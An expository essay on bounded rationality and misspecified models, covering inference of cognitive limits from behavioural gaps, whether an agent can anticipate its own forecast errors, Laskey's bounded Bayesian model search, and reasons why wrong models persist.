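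Fleig-Goldstein compares this to astronomy. Once astronomers had accounted for the way Jupiter and Saturn disturb each other, they could see that Uranus was also off course. This led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

His main psychological example is how people sort things into categories, such as insects that sting and insects that don't. The ideal method considers every possible way to group the insects, which takes far too much computation. People consistently depart from it in two ways. Their answers depend on the order in which they saw the insects, and they choose each grouping with about the probability the ideal method assigns it, so they choose one with a 10% chance of being correct about 10% of the time. Sanborn and colleagues showed that both effects would occur if people kept only one grouping in mind and updated it partly at random.

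In 2014 Thomas Icard found in simulations that agents did better if they kept ten groupings in mind, but he suggested that for people a second grouping isn't worth the effort. In his simulations, this would be true if the effort of keeping it outweighed about 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that gaps are better evidence about how the mind works than matches, because different good methods give the same right answers. Similarly, two students who give the same wrong answer in an exam are more likely to have cheated than two who give the same right one.

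But a gap can have many causes. The data may be bad, or the researchers may have misunderstood what people want or miscalculated the best behaviour. People may also not make the best use of their resources. Fleig-Goldstein therefore adopts a safeguard much like Lieder and Griffiths', requiring a new limit to also improve predictions in areas other than the one that suggested it. He says Icard's costs still have to pass this test, so for now they are a hypothesis.

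Astronomy also shows how the strategy can mislead. Astronomers attributed a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, but the cause was an error in Newton's theory of gravity. Psychology's counterpart to Newton's theory is the assumption that people make the best use of limited resources, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Fleig-Goldstein expects the limits that researchers discover to hold even if this assumption is false, just as estimates of the planets' masses held up when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. This is plausible for limits that researchers can measure in other ways, such as memory capacity, but less so for Icard's costs, which he inferred by assuming that people weigh costs against benefits optimally.

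### When a prediction has failed

A claim to anticipate errors needs a prediction made in advance. Suppose people look at an object, walk three steps and then choose a turning, without being able to go back, and they choose correctly 76% of the time. They may have a 20% chance of forgetting the object at each step, and guess when they have forgotten it. Or they may fail to look properly on 49% of trials and guess on those. The two explanations predict different accuracy at other distances.

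| Explanation | No steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting | 100% | 76% | 55% |
| Not looking | 76% | 76% | 76% |

An observer who favours forgetting should write down 55% for the ten-step corridor before the test. With 100 trials, the standard error is about 5 points, so a result above 65% would count as a failed prediction. A few wrong turns after ten steps wouldn't support forgetting over the other explanation, because both predict some. The observer should also write down where they expect no errors. If people often go wrong when there are no steps to walk, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

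A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. People might remember the object but not care which way they turn. They might also make up for forgetting by looking at the object more often, as Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agents did. If people can look as long as they like, a longer corridor might lead to more looking instead of more wrong turns. An observer can revise the explanation after a failure, but the revised version needs a new test.

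### Can an agent foresee its own errors?

If an observer tells a house owner that their winter forecasts are 400 dollars too high on average, the owner can lower them by 400. An owner who already knew this would have done so. More generally, let $I$ be everything an agent knows, and suppose its forecast of $Y$ is the average it expects given that knowledge, $m = E[Y \mid I]$. Then

$$E[m - Y \mid I] = m - E[Y \mid I] = 0.$$

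An agent with coherent beliefs can't expect its current or future forecasts to be too high or too low on average. If the owner is sure that next week they will expect 16,000 dollars for the house, they should expect 16,000 now.

Under this argument, the agent can still expect errors, even ones that usually go in one direction. An insurer who gives a flood a 1% chance expects this figure to be slightly too high in 99 years out of 100 and far too low in the remaining year. The argument also relies on the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. The forecaster who was almost certain that it rains on 50% of days expected no error on average, but overstated the chance of rain by 20 percentage points every day. A coherent agent can therefore have a systematic distortion, and it can't anticipate one that follows from its own beliefs.

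A bounded agent may also not have worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Take the owner who reuses the final-day forecast of 15,000 dollars on earlier days. This owner may realise that extra offers make the forecast too low without having calculated the correct figure of 16,250. In that case a rough correction can help. If a forecast is too low by $b$ on average, raising it by $c$ reduces its average squared error whenever

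$$(b-c)^2 < b^2, \quad\text{that is, when } 0 < c < 2b.$$

Here $b$ is 1,250, so the owner gains by adding any amount below 2,500 dollars. After adding 1,000, the owner may no longer know whether the forecast is too low or too high. An agent that knows the direction of an error and can adjust its forecast will therefore tend to adjust it until the direction is unclear.

Often the agent knows only that its kind of model makes errors. An owner who merges the seasons may know that the merged figure is wrong for both, but not remember which season brings higher offers. An agent can also allow for a limit without being able to tell when it has made an error. Zhu and colleagues' agents can't know what they have forgotten, but the policies they learned under that limit make them look again.

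### Laskey's search over small models

Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, studied an agent that treats its models as provisional and keeps checking them against rivals. The agent forecasts a series of events. Ideally, it would average the forecasts of a large set of models, weighted by how probable each is given the data, but this takes too much computation. It can work with only two models at a time. It makes its forecast with the current model, picks a rival at random and gives each a score:

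$$\text{prior probability} \times \text{probability of all past data under the model}.$$

The agent switches if the rival scores higher. It then picks another rival and repeats the comparison. Laskey proved that the agent's forecasts will converge to the correct ones if the set is finite and contains the correct model, and the agent keeps returning to each model indefinitely. She compares the process to Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists keep a theory despite anomalies until a very different one replaces it.

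To score a new rival model, the agent needs all its past data. An agent with less memory can compare two models using only the data from a trial period, but it never settles on one. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the agent starts with two equally probable models. One gives a 30% chance of rain every day and the other gives 50%. After a ten-day trial, the 50% model ends up more probable whenever it has rained on at least four days.

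| Length of each trial | How often the correct model wins | Average forecast afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 65% | 37% |
| 100 days | 98% | 30% |

An observer who knows the climate can predict that, with ten-day trials, the agent's forecast will be too high by 7 points on average. The agent can't predict this, because the same procedure would make its forecast about 3 points too low if it really rained on half of all days. It can know that it will sometimes switch to the wrong model, but not whether its forecast will be too high or too low on average.

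Longer trials reduce these mistakes, but the agent then takes longer to abandon a bad model. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them. She also notes that forgetting may be useful if the environment changes slowly and no model in the set is correct, because the agent can then switch to a model that has predicted well recently.

If none of the models is correct, an agent with full memory normally settles on the one with the best average score, as in Berk's theorem. Comparing two models shows which is better, but both may be bad.

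### Why some wrong models survive

The simplest reason an agent keeps a wrong model is that it never considers a better one. It can also keep the wrong model if the better one makes the same predictions about everything the agent observes. For example, the salesperson in a Berk-Nash equilibrium visits only large shops and assumes that small shops have the same 30% success rate. A rival model with a separate rate for small shops also predicts 30% for large ones, so visits to large shops can't provide evidence for one model over the other. An agent like Laskey's would therefore keep the merged model unless the rival had a higher prior probability. Her theorem allows this because it covers only forecasts of events the agent observes.

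The salesperson could find the error by visiting small shops. According to the merged model, each such visit is worth 0.3 less than a visit to a large shop, so five visits would seem to lose 1.5. The true success rate is 90%, so the five visits would probably produce four or five orders. That would happen only about 3% of the time if the rate were 30%. A salesperson who trusts the model won't make these visits, but one who knows that such models are often wrong might think the test worthwhile.

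A wrong model may also survive because it leads to better results than a more accurate one. For example, a commuter might think a 30-minute journey takes 20 minutes, but have a clock that is 10 minutes fast, so they arrive exactly on time. If they correct their estimate of the journey but not the clock, they will arrive 10 minutes early. They will therefore keep the old estimate if they judge models by punctuality, but switch to the new one if they judge them by how well they predict journey times. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* studies which models persist when agents' payoffs depend on each other's choices, and contrasts this with work on single agents by Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023).
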